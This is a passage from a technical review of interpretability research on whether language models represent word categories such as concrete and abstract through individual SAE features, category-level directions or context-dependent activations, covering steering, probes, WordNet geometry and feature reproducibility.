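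Chlapanis and colleagues started with 426 nouns that people had rated as strongly sensorimotor (tied to perception or movement), social, related to internal states such as emotions, or abstract. Another language model wrote ten riddle-like sentences for each noun, all ending in that noun. The researchers removed the noun and recorded which features were active just before it would have appeared. For each noun, they took each feature's median strength over the ten sentences. A feature became a candidate for a category if its median was above zero for at least five of the category's nouns.

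This step alone could have picked out features that respond to the sentences rather than the nouns, because the instructions for the sensorimotor, social and internal-state nouns asked for sentences that fitted the category's theme. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore used a separate set of 751 nouns, with human ratings on 14 dimensions, and three prompts that asked the model to list each noun's properties. The wording was the same for every noun, so the theme of a sentence could no longer reveal the category. For most dimensions, the best feature's strength correlated with the human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8.

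Selection could still have inflated the correlations somewhat, because the best feature was chosen by its correlation on these same 751 nouns. For unrelated quantities, correlations over 751 words typically vary by about 1/√751, or 0.04, so even the best of 10,000 unrelated features would reach only about 0.15. The reported correlations are higher than that, so selection alone is unlikely to explain them.

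It is less clear that these features represent the broad categories. Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the best features with pages on Neuronpedia, which covers only some layers. The sensory feature (correlation 0.575) responded mainly to edible foods, and the social feature (correlation 0.375) mainly to family relations. A food feature can track sensory ratings well because foods have strong tastes and smells, but it would be of little use for words like "thunder" or "velvet". Many of the concrete features in the 270M model were similarly narrow.

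Brain recordings provide a more indirect test. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used brain scans of eight people listening to 200 sentences. The scans measured activity in voxels, which are small blocks of brain tissue. Some voxels respond more to sentences with abstract meanings and others to sentences with concrete ones. Lepori and colleagues ran the sentences through Gemma 2 2B, averaged each SAE feature over each sentence, and looked for a small set of features that predicted each voxel's response. On sentences left out of the fitting, these features predicted responses about as well as the model's full activations.

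Different features predicted activity in the abstract and concrete voxels, and this pattern was consistent across the eight people. A feature for scenery predicted lower activity in 156 of the 160 abstract voxels, and a feature for emotions and relationships predicted higher activity in 144. A feature for people involved in events predicted lower activity in abstract voxels but did not reliably predict activity in concrete ones. If both groups followed a single direction from concrete to abstract, one would expect each feature to have opposite effects in the two groups.

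The consistency partly results from how Lepori and colleagues chose the voxels. All 160 abstract voxels qualified because their responses followed the same abstract–concrete pattern over these sentences, so similar features should predict them. The feature lists also came from fits to all 200 sentences, though the accuracy tests used held-out ones. Because the features were averages over sentences, they may reflect a sentence's topic rather than the kind of words in it.

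Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, designed their procedure to address the objection. Their system of AI agents first finds features that separate groups of prompts, such as Spanish prompts from those in other languages. A language model then screens these candidates and keeps only 0.2–4.0%. The first search is deliberately broad, but the low share kept shows that a feature's ability to separate the prompts used to find it means little.

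To test a label, the system writes 12 new prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then revises the label if it fails. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the labels, a revised label beat the original for about 79% of 300 features. One feature's label changed from "knowledge and understanding expressions" about technology to informal French phrasing. For another feature, the tests did not settle whether the label should be code and equations or medical research, so the system flagged it as polysemantic, meaning that no single label fits.

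### Whether changing a feature changes the output

Neither Peng and colleagues nor Lepori and colleagues tested whether their features affect a language model's output. The evidence on that point comes mainly from steering. For example, when Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal strength, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

Their experiments with a feature for errors in code are more informative. The feature responded to mistakes in Python, C and Scheme, but not to typos in English prose. When they increased its activation on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they set its activation to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault.

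Brinkmann and colleagues steered single grammatical features while Llama-3-8B translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to change the translation's tense, number or gender, and it rarely changed other grammatical properties. For some properties one feature was not enough, and the steering strength had to be tuned for each property and language. Some features that strongly influenced a probe had little effect on the translation.

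Chlapanis and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B while it listed properties of abstract nouns. Strengthening the best social feature increased the number of social properties by 14.7%. The increase was 9.4% for internal states and 5.3% for sensory content. They regard this only as a check on the labels, because artificially strengthening a feature overrides what the model would normally do.

Ablation is closer to a test of normal use, but Brinkmann and colleagues measured its effect on their probes rather than on the model's output. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, and removing only the highest-ranked quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. A large drop from removing that quarter was to be expected, because the ranking counted each feature's influence on the probes as well as the number of languages in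 which it mattered. The result is therefore limited evidence that a small shared set is important.

The code-error feature comes closest to showing that a model relies on a single feature, since suppressing it on faulty code changed the prediction in the expected way. But suppressing it with a large negative value also pushes the activation in the opposite direction, beyond just removing the feature.

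## The case for category-level geometry

The category-level view locates a category in its activations as a group. The best evidence for it is that directions for hundreds of categories also pick out words that were not used to find them, and that the angles between the directions follow the hierarchy of meanings. However, much of this evidence comes from vectors that do not depend on context, and the larger studies did not test whether a single direction still works when the format changes.

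### A precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had a similar dispute about the brain. Some areas on its underside respond much more to one kind of object than to others, and the best-known responds most to faces. Haxby and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, asked whether the category of an object could be read only from such areas. They scanned people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs and other objects, and split each person's scans into two halves. To identify a category in one half, they checked whether its pattern of activity correlated better with the same category in the other half than with a different one.

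They then repeated the test without the places that responded most to the categories being compared. Accuracy barely fell, so the weaker responses elsewhere also carried information about the category.

The equivalent in a language model would be to remove the features that respond most to concrete words and train a new probe on what remains. Brinkmann and colleagues' ablations lowered the accuracy of their grammar probes, but that drop doesn't show whether a new probe could still detect the category.

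### Animals, mammals and birds

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what the geometry of categories should look like at a model's last step, where it turns its final activation λ into probabilities for the next token. Each token y has a fixed output vector γ(y), called its unembedding, and its probability is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). For two tokens, this gives

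log [P(y₁) / P(y₀)] = λ · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

Adding a vector ℓ to the activation therefore changes the log odds by ℓ · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), whatever the prompt was.

Park and colleagues require that adding the vector for "animal" make animal words more likely without making mammals more likely relative to birds. All animal words must then have the same dot product with the vector. All other words must share a lower value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues also fix the vector's length, so that for a category w

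ℓ_w · g(y) = ‖ℓ_w‖² if y belongs to w, and 0 otherwise,

where g(y) is the unembedding after a change of coordinates. Without a fixed length, ℓ_w would be only a direction, and it would make no sense to add or subtract the vectors of different categories.

A toy case in three dimensions meets these conditions. Let the vectors be (1, 0, 0) for animal, (1, 1, 0) for mammal and (1, 0, 1) for bird. Four words then have these dot products:

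| Word | g(y) | Animal | Mammal | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| owl | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| snake | (1, −1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| rock | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector makes all three animals more likely relative to "rock" but leaves the odds of "dog" against "owl" unchanged. The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a refinement, (0, 1, 0), which is at a right angle to the animal vector. The bird vector minus the mammal vector, (0, −1, 1), is also at a right angle to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that both right angles follow from their definitions whenever one category contains another.

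A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish then forms a shape called a polytope, with one corner for each alternative, in this case a triangle. If the model can give the alternatives any combination of probabilities, k alternatives span k − 1 dimensions, so three need a plane and no single direction can represent them all.

The right angles depend on how one measures angles, a problem Yao and colleagues raised for category directions in general. Park and colleagues whitened the unembeddings, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, and adjusted the activations to keep the model's predictions the same. Without the rescaling, the right angles disappeared.

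### Testing the geometry on WordNet

WordNet is a database that arranges English words by meaning, with "dog" below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". Park and colleagues took the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, an older Google model. They estimated each category's vector as

ℓ_w ∝ C_w⁻¹ m_w,

where m_w is the average of the category's word vectors and C_w is their covariance, which measures how they spread around that average. Dividing by the spread gives less weight to directions in which the members differ from one another, so the members end up with similar scores.

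Park and colleagues used 70% of the nouns in each category to estimate the category's vector and held out the rest to check it. The theory predicts that, after dividing by ‖ℓ_w‖², members of the category will score 1 and other words 0. The held-out nouns averaged close to 1 for most categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out nouns also scored close to 0. The Gemma 3 270M study did not include this kind of check on new words.

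They also calculated the effect of moving from plant towards animal. On average, the log odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.13, while those of reptile words against mammal words changed by −0.06. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs, so individual pairs did shift. This test is less independent than the first because it used the same words that were used to estimate the vectors.

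The right angles were more controversial. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* and a shorter post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, argued that they appear almost everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. One example was a right angle between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy, although neither emotion is a kind of the other. Park, first author of the original paper, replied that the critics had not estimated a vector for joy. Using their word lists, he obtained a cosine similarity of 0.68, or an angle of about 47 degrees.

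He also agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper added two. The first replaced each category's parent with a random category, which moved the cosine far from zero. This baseline is easy to beat because when two vectors are unrelated and equally long, their difference has a cosine of −0.71 with the vector that was subtracted.

The second baseline, the shuffled vectors, shows that a right angle can arise even when vectors are grouped without regard to meaning. Suppose the word vectors are all at right angles to one another, each with squared length d, and a parent category has N words. The parent's average has a dot product of d/N with each of its words, and so also with itself and with the average of any subset. The child's average minus the parent's is therefore at a right angle to the parent's, even if the child is an arbitrary subset of the parent's words,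 such as "dog, sandwich, running".

To break this link, Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words. In the calculation above, the child's average then includes words missing from the parent's, which makes the cosine negative, about −0.24 for a child with half the parent's words. The shuffled vectors lost their right angles in this test, but the real ones kept them. The fact that the child's words are also the parent's therefore does not fully explain the real vectors' right angles.

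### An explanation from word statistics

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that explanation: words that are close in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. They measure the association between words i and j as

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words near each other and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. M is zero if the words are unrelated. For a small hierarchy of organisms, M falls roughly as f(s) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235s), where s is the number of steps between the words in the hierarchy.

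These associations largely determine the vectors of word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on its neighbours in text. In an example with only four words (bird, fish, flower and tree), bird and fish are two steps apart, as are flower and tree, while each animal is four steps from each plant. The variance along the split between animals and plants is f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4) = 2.11, and the variance along the split between bird and fish is f(0) − f(2) = 1.80. The broad split has the greater variance as long as association falls with distance, and Nava and Wyart prove a general version of this for larger trees.

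The split between flowers and trees and the split between birds and fish have the same variance, 1.80, so any rotated pair of directions in the plane of these two splits would describe the data equally well. Nava and Wyart therefore compare subspaces rather than individual directions. Across many WordNet hierarchies of 15 words, both word2vec vectors and the unembeddings of Gemma 2B matched the predicted subspaces much better than the same vectors with shuffled labels.

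Vectors built only from the fitted curve also came close to passing Park and colleagues' test for right angles, so the right angles are weak evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. They still support the category-level view in one respect, because the geometry comes from associations among all the words and does not depend on a detector for "animal". Nava and Wyart excluded candidate words with more than one meaning, so the geometry may not extend to words like "trunk".

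### Categories in the middle layers

An unembedding is the same in every prompt, so results about unembeddings cannot show whether a category keeps its direction when the prompt's format changes. They also cover only single-token words. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies in the intermediate layers of four models and included names with several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth".

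They used prompts such as "Osaka is part of" to learn a linear map from the activation of "Osaka" to the representation of its parent, "Japan". They trained a separate map for each level of the hierarchy and each of five domains. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method's accuracy in finding the correct parent ranged from 52% for research topics to 93% for organizations.

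The information occupied about 150 to 250 dimensions in models whose activations have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. Each domain had its own subspace, but the arrangement inside it was similar across domains. A simpler method, which took the average activation of a parent's members as the parent's direction, was much less accurate, at 29–47%. A difference of means, the easiest category direction to compute, may therefore miss structure that other methods find. Sakata and colleagues showed that their maps extend to new places, but they used one prompt template in all the experiments and so did not test whether the maps extend to new formats.

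The most direct evidence about concreteness comes from *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026). The study used human ratings and other measures of 58 word properties, including concreteness, emotional tone and frequency, for subsets of almost 10,000 words. Linear probes were trained to predict these values from the activations at each layer of ten models. The activations were taken in three ways: from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and from an average over 50 ordinary sentences.

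Context helped with every property and raised the median proportion of variation that the probes explained (R²) by 0.106. Averaging over sentences worked best. Frequency was easiest to read in early layers, while concreteness and emotional tone peaked later, and this order was similar across models. But the layer where a property appeared strongest depended on how Tikhomirova and Wulff extracted the activations. With words alone, the peaks came later and were more pronounced.

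Their main score subtracts the R² of a control probe trained on shuffled ratings. That R² was always negative, falling as low as −0.58, so subtracting it raises the score, and part of a high score can come from the control probe's poor fit. The gain from context is almost the same in the unadjusted figures, so it does not depend on this subtraction.

These results show separation in several formats, including for concreteness, with far more words than CharlesL's 20. But Tikhomirova and Wulff trained a separate probe for each of the three formats, so the results do not show that the formats share a direction.

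### Features that form groups

Groups of SAE features can show structure that no single feature captures. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for features that are often active on the same token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They scored each pair of features by the Jaccard similarity between the sets of tokens that activated them, then removed weak links until the features fell into separate clusters.

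One cluster in Gemma 2 2B was active on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. A central feature was active in all of them, and others responded to phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". No feature in the cluster was specific to "many of" or "almost all of". The "some of" feature was more active than the "all of" feature for "many of", and less active for "almost all of". The phrases therefore formed a gradual scale, which a researcher would miss by looking only at which features were active.

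Clarke and colleagues searched the clusters for ones they could interpret, so this example doesn't show how common such groups are. Most features in the clusters also made sense individually. Clusters became smaller and rarer as the dictionaries grew, which suggests that some group structure reflects a shortage of features. That fits Peng and colleagues' theory, in which small SAEs can have features for only the most common concepts. Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster with much more distinct categories in another SAE of the same size that had fewer features active at a time.

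Earlier, *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found groups on a much larger scale. It grouped the 16,000 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B by how often they were active in the same 256-token stretch. Features that were active together also tended to have similar directions. When the paper divided the features into two groups, one was mainly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. The match between grouping by activity and grouping by direction was 954 standard deviations above chance, which rules out a random arrangement but does not mean that the match was close. These groups also follow the subject of a document, a much broader distinction than a word category.

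Li and colleagues also looked for parallelograms such as man, woman, king and queen, in which the step from "man" to "woman" should equal the step from "king" to "queen". At first they found mostly noise. In the earliest layer of Gemma 2 2B, the direction of greatest variation was word length, and the parallelograms became much clearer after they removed irrelevant directions like this one. This matters for category directions because, if the abstract words in a study are longer than the concrete ones, the difference between the two averages will partly reflect length.

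The same activations can also look like separate detectors or like a shared geometry, depending on the analysis. In one experiment, Gemma 3 1B wrote two stories for each of twelve emotions, and the experimenter trained an SAE with 2,304 features on the activations. When only the features exclusive to each emotion were compared, the cosine similarity between any two emotions was zero. It had to be, because no two emotions shared a feature, so every term in the dot product was zero. With all features included, the similarities were between 0.95 and 0.99.

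The experimenter also applied principal component analysis to the average activations for the twelve emotions. The first component accounted for 36.0% of the variation and separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones (valence). The second accounted for 19.3% and followed how excited or calm the emotions were (arousal). Twelve averages vary in at most 11 dimensions, so an even spread would give each component about 9%. Unlike the zeros, this pattern did not follow from the method, but two stories per emotion are too few to separate an emotion from the events in its stories.

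### A coarse feature or an unused direction

A defender of the individual-feature view can reply that a category direction is one broad feature that a better SAE would find. This may be correct for some categories. Peng and colleagues found features for parent categories in their largest SAEs, and if such a feature is active for every member in every format, the two views describe the same thing.

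The toy example shows why an SAE might miss the animal direction, even though the mammal and bird vectors both score 1 on it. The SAE could reconstruct the mammal vector (1, 1, 0) from an animal feature and a refinement, each with a strength of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. Using a single mammal feature with a strength of √2 would lower the penalty to about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours separate features for mammals and birds and no feature for animals. Park and colleagues suggest that the directions for animal, mammal and bird overlap so much that SAEs may struggle to separate them. They propose looking for the parent and its refinements instead.

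The reply also works less well for structures with several dimensions. A triangle with mammal, bird and fish at its corners needs at least two directions, and Nava and Wyart's equal splits allow infinitely many choices of those directions. Gerasimov and colleagues argue for a similar distinction between features and subspaces in SAEs trained with different seeds.

The objection that a probe can find a direction the model ignores is harder to answer. The same doubt applies to Haxby and colleagues' brain scans, since a researcher may read a pattern that no other part of the brain uses. Sakata and colleagues tested whether the model uses such a direction by subtracting the vector for one parent and adding the vector for another, for example replacing France with Germany in "Paris is part of". They counted a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one.

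On the organisms that all four models classified correctly, the method identified the right parent 90% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B and 80% of the time in Qwen3 14B. The interventions succeeded 65% of the time in Llama but 12% in Qwen. For research topics, they succeeded 12% to 19% of the time across the four models, although accuracy was 53% to 69%. A failed intervention does not prove that the model ignores the information, because the added vector may have been too weak or slightly wrong. But the interventions can affect the output very differently in two models even when the method is similarly accurate in both.

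Park and colleagues' vectors avoid part of this problem, because any movement of the final activation along them changes the odds of the category's words. This doesn't show whether earlier layers move the activation along these vectors when the model predicts an animal word.

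## The case that context reshapes every word

On the contextual view, neither a fixed set of features nor a fixed category direction is enough, because a change of context moves each word's activation differently. Two studies from 2026 measured these movements and found that a large part was the same for every word, which does not change the difference between two categories, but another large part was specific to each word. The word-specific part could make a fixed direction fail, though neither study tested this for abstract and concrete words.

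### A new sense or a new wording

When a feature stops responding to a word in a new context, this counts against fixed detectors only if the word's meaning has stayed the same. A finance feature should stop responding to "bank" when it means the side of a river, but a minerals feature should not stop responding to "limestone" just because the prompt now begins with "Describe". It therefore matters whether a study has measured changes in meaning or only changes in the surrounding words.

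Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, describe a way to keep a word's written form fixed while its sense varies. They collect occurrences of "current" from Wikipedia articles on electricity, finance and physical geography. At the start of the network, every occurrence has the same vector, apart from any information about its position. If their vectors later separate by subject, context must have separated them. As with CharlesL's Wikipedia sentences, though, the separation could come from the articles' subjects rather than the word's sense.

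*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared the two kinds of change directly. The researchers placed about 160 words with unrelated senses, such as "bank", and about 90 with related senses, such as "mouse", in pairs of sentences and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between each word's two activations. As a control, they reordered sentences, as in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the median distance was 0.546 for words with unrelated senses. Reordering also moved words' activations, but less than half as far, with a median distance of 0.223.

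The comparison may exaggerate the effect of sense, because the sentences for two senses also differ in topic and vocabulary, while the reordered sentences contain the same words. Llama processes text from left to right, so in the test sentence "The bank of the river was muddy", its activation at "bank" cannot depend on "river". Two unrelated sentences that use "bank" in the same sense would be a fairer control.

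The size of the movement also depends on the layer. In all three models that Scott and colleagues tested, the distance between senses peaked in the middle layers and then shrank. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median fell from 0.63 to 0.42. Over the same layers, the next-word predictions moved further apart, so a small distance between two activations does not mean the difference has little effect. CharlesL's main measurements came from a late layer of Gemma 3 270M, and at that depth the distances in the other models had already shrunk.

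### How context moves each word

Hu and colleagues studied changes of wording with a much larger set of words. They treat a word as a cloud of activations, one for each context in which it appears. If r(w, τ) is the activation of word w in context τ, and τ₀ is a neutral context, the word's displacement is

φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀).

The neutral context was the template "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. Five other templates directed the model to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it.

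Displacement does not necessarily harm a category direction. Let d(τ) be the concrete average minus the abstract average in context τ. Then

d(τ) = d(τ₀) + (average φ of concrete words) − (average φ of abstract words).

If every word moves by the same vector, the average shifts of concrete and abstract words cancel and the direction between the two categories stays the same. If words move differently but in ways unrelated to concreteness, the average shifts still roughly cancel, though the words in each category may spread out and become harder to separate. The direction changes only if concrete and abstract words move differently on average.

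SAE features are more fragile because each is active only above a threshold, so even a shift shared by all words can change which features are active. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2, and the encoder gives concrete words 2.5 and abstract words 1. If a new format lowers every value by 1, the gap between the categories is still 1.5, but the feature is no longer active for concrete words.

Hu and colleagues used 23 models with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. In four of them, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they scaled the displacements of about 1,000 words to length 1 and applied principal component analysis. The leading component explained only 7 to 15% of the variance, so they conclude that no single direction dominates.

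A defender of stable directions can reply that this figure leaves out the movement that all words share, because principal component analysis subtracts the average first. Another measure in the same study can be used to estimate that shared movement. The mean squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or a typical angle θ of about 38 to 50 degrees. Unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. If every displacement were at the typical angle, the average direction would account for cos²θ of the squared length, or roughly 42–63%. The leading component of the remainder would then account for only about 3–8% of the total.

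The reply is therefore about half right. For a given change of template, one vector describes about half of the movement, and Hu and colleagues accept that steering with a single vector is a useful approximation. The rest of the movement differs from word to word, and no single additional direction captures much of it.

### Concrete words move more alike

The word-specific half varies partly with a word's meaning. Hu and colleagues measured the angle between each word's displacement and the average direction, and compared it with human ratings of concreteness. More concrete words stayed closer to the average direction, with rank correlations from −0.21 to −0.41 across the four models and three depths. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved a shorter distance (−0.22 to −0.32). The correlation between concreteness and distance was negative in some models and layers and positive in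 others.

This could help explain why Gemma 3 270M had more format-robust features for concrete words than for abstract ones. If a new format moves concrete words together, they are more likely to keep the features they share. Abstract words move in more varied directions, so a feature may stop activating for some of them. Hu and colleagues' word list makes this better evidence than CharlesL's comparison of 20 words. They balanced the list so that concreteness was almost unrelated to the number of close neighbours.

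But the effect is modest. A rank correlation of −0.41 accounts for about 17% of the variation in ranks, and one of −0.21 for about 4%. Hu and colleagues did not examine SAE features, and all their models were larger than Gemma 3 270M. Their templates also prompt the model to consider different aspects of a word, which is a bigger change than replacing "Limestone is" with "Describe limestone:".

The angle also measures how far a word departs from the other words within one template. An abstract word that departed in the same way in all five templates would have a high score, even though its own movement would be predictable. The angle also does not show the direction in which a word departs. Calculating d(τ) requires the average displacement of each category, which the correlations do not provide. The category direction could therefore stay the same even though abstract words scatter more.

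### Relations that models share

Hu and colleagues also tested whether one model's displacements could predict another's. They measured how similar different words' displacements were in Qwen2.5-7B. To predict a new word's displacement in a second model, they averaged other words' displacements in that model, giving more weight to words whose displacements were more similar to the new word's in Qwen. If "velvet" moved like "silk" in Qwen, for example, the method would predict that it also moves like "silk" in Llama.

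Even after the average displacement was subtracted, the predictions pointed partly in the right direction in all three target models. With shuffled weights, they were no better than chance. Noise in one model could not predict word-specific movements in another, so at least some of these movements reflect something the models share, such as the meanings of the words or how people use them.

The positions of the words relative to one another were also similar across models. For each model, Hu and colleagues built a table of how similar every pair of words was. They then compared the tables using a score that is 1 when one table is a scaled copy of the other. At matching depths, most pairs of models scored above 0.7. Hu and colleagues suggest that concepts can be both stable and flexible because context moves each word while the relations between words remain consistent.

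These comparisons show that two models have similar relations in the same context, but not that the relations survive a change of context. That would support the category-level view, but testing it requires comparing the tables for two templates within one model.

### "Walk" as a noun and as a verb

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, separated the shared and word-specific parts of a word's movement. They studied words that belong to two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. If M[i,c] is the average activation of word i in class c, then

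M[i,c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i,c).

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is what the word adds in both classes, and β(c) is what the class adds to every word. The interaction term, γ(i,c), covers whatever is specific to this word in this class.

A toy example with two numbers per activation shows how to calculate the terms:

| Word | Noun | Verb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | (6, 3) | (8, 7) | (7, 5) |
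| run | (4, 5) | (2, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Average | (5, 4) | (5, 6) | (5, 5) |

The overall average μ is (5, 5). "Walk" averages (7, 5), so α(walk) is (2, 0). Verbs average (5, 6), so β(verb) is (0, 1). Together these terms predict (7, 6) for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is (8, 7), so the interaction is (1, 1).

The average change from noun to verb is (0, 2), but "walk" changes by (2, 4) and "run" by (−2, 0). A probe that uses the average direction gives "run" the same score as a noun and as a verb, although its two activations differ. If the columns were formats instead of classes, the change in β would be the displacement that all words share, and the change in γ would be the part specific to each word.

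Because γ is whatever the other terms leave over, it also absorbs noise. A word's average over 15 sentences is only an estimate, and the squared length of a noisy estimate is too large on average. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the occurrences of each word into two halves, estimate γ separately in each, and take the dot product of the two estimates. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two halves, this gives

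(γ + e₁) · (γ + e₂) = ‖γ‖² + γ · e₂ + e₁ · γ + e₁ · e₂.

The errors are independent and average zero, so the last three terms also average zero and only the true squared length remains. Houghton and colleagues checked the method on artificial activations. When the interaction made up 10% of the structure, the typical estimate was 10.1%. When there was no interaction, the method wrongly detected one about 5% of the time, the rate expected with a 95% confidence interval.

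### An interaction that nobody planted

The interaction could come from the language, if it treats certain combinations of word and class specially, or from the network itself. To separate these explanations, Houghton and colleagues created artificial languages with 60 word forms, four classes and 400 contexts, and trained small networks with one hidden layer to predict the next token. They controlled how much the next token depended on particular combinations of form and class.

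Networks with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, showed a detectable interaction between word and class in 45% of runs even when the task did not depend on one. The expected false-positive rate was 5%. For example, suppose a word contributes 1 or −1 to a number in the hidden layer, and its class also contributes 1 or −1. The four possible totals are 2, 0, 0 and −2, which the ReLU turns into 2, 0, 0 and 0. Changing the class then changes the result by 2 for the word that contributes 1, but has no effect for the word that contributes −1. A network without such a function cannot produce this interaction, because it only adds and rescales its inputs.

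A word-specific change therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned anything special about that word. Even in the widest artificial networks, though, this unplanted interaction made up a median of only 0.56% of the structure. Language models apply functions of this kind in every layer, so more of their interaction could come from the same source.

### The interaction in six language models

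Houghton and colleagues then applied the decomposition to six language models. Three came from the Pythia family, which trained on about 300 billion tokens of varied text, and three trained on a 100-million-word corpus of language of the kind children encounter. The researchers used 78 word forms that occurred at least ten times each as a noun and as a verb, and 49 nouns that occurred as often as subjects and as objects. In the final layer, the components had these shares:

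| Component | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word, α | 66–84% | 83–90% |
| Class, β | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction, γ | 10–25% | 5–9% |
| β as a share of the change between classes | 25–41% | 37–52% |

The last row follows from the others. When a word changes class, α cancels, leaving only β and γ, so the shared part of the change is β/(β + γ). A single noun–verb direction therefore captures between a quarter and two-fifths of how a word's average activation changes. More of the change between subject and object is shared across words, and the interaction is smaller. That fits the distinction between sense and wording, since "walk" often means something different as a verb, while "dog" means the same whether the dog bites or someone bites it.

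The largest component, however, is the word itself, which favours the category-level view. Concreteness is mainly a property of a word, not of its grammatical role, so a direction for it would depend mostly on α, the part that stays the same. But these shares describe averages over many sentences. For a single occurrence, the word accounts for only 19–38% of the variation in the activation, the class for 1–3% and the interaction for 2–8%. The remaining 56–72% comes from the context. A category direction could therefore be stable on average and still misclassify many individual occurrences.

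Houghton and colleagues also removed the shared noun–verb direction and trained a new probe for each word on what was left. In the largest model of each family, the probes still distinguished noun from verb uses with 90–94% accuracy and subjects from objects with 80–84%, where guessing would give 50%. Information about the class can therefore also be found outside the shared direction.

Some of this information could come from neighbouring words, such as "the" before a noun or "to" before a verb. To check, Houghton and colleagues predicted each activation from that of the preceding token, using a map they had trained on other words. The prediction accounted for only 8–21% of the interaction in the final layer. They ran this check on the averages but not on the probes, which classified individual occurrences and could have used the preceding word.

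### When a direction reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that context can reverse a direction's meaning as well as scatter words around it. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. To make the probe robust, they trained it both without context and after an instruction to answer everything with the opposite of the truth.

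They then gave the model a conversation in which an AI system discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it comes to describe itself as a god. The probe still worked on basic science questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic it rated the non-factual answers as more factual than the factual ones. The change was much weaker after a clearly fictional story, and a smaller Gemma model with 4 billion parameters showed little change in either conversation.

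Factuality is not a word category, and these conversations changed which answers the model was likely to give. Nothing in a prompt like "Describe limestone:" would lead the model to treat limestone as abstract. Still, the probe worked in two very different contexts before it failed in a third, and the science questions alone would not have revealed the failure. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers who label SAE features similarly assume that each feature keeps one meaning throughout a text. A comparable test of concreteness would use a context that bears on the category itself, such as a story about a ship called Justice that runs aground.

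## Whether a retrained dictionary yields the same features

One way to test whether a feature belongs to the model is to retrain the SAE from a different seed, using the same model and text. A feature that belongs to the model should return, and one that doesn't return may depend on the seed. In the two main studies, about 30% of features returned for one model and 75% for another. Some returning features respond to words with related meanings, which supports the individual-feature view. But the features that fail to return occupy much the same region of activation space each time, which supports the category-level view. Neither study tested the features of a chosen word category.

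### Matching two dictionaries

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 230 in one SAE has no connection with feature 230 in another. Researchers therefore pair features by their directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's vectors and once on the decoder's. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

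A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two matching features can still differ considerably. But chance would almost never produce a match, because in GPT-2's 768 dimensions the best of 16,384 random candidates would have a similarity of only about 0.15.

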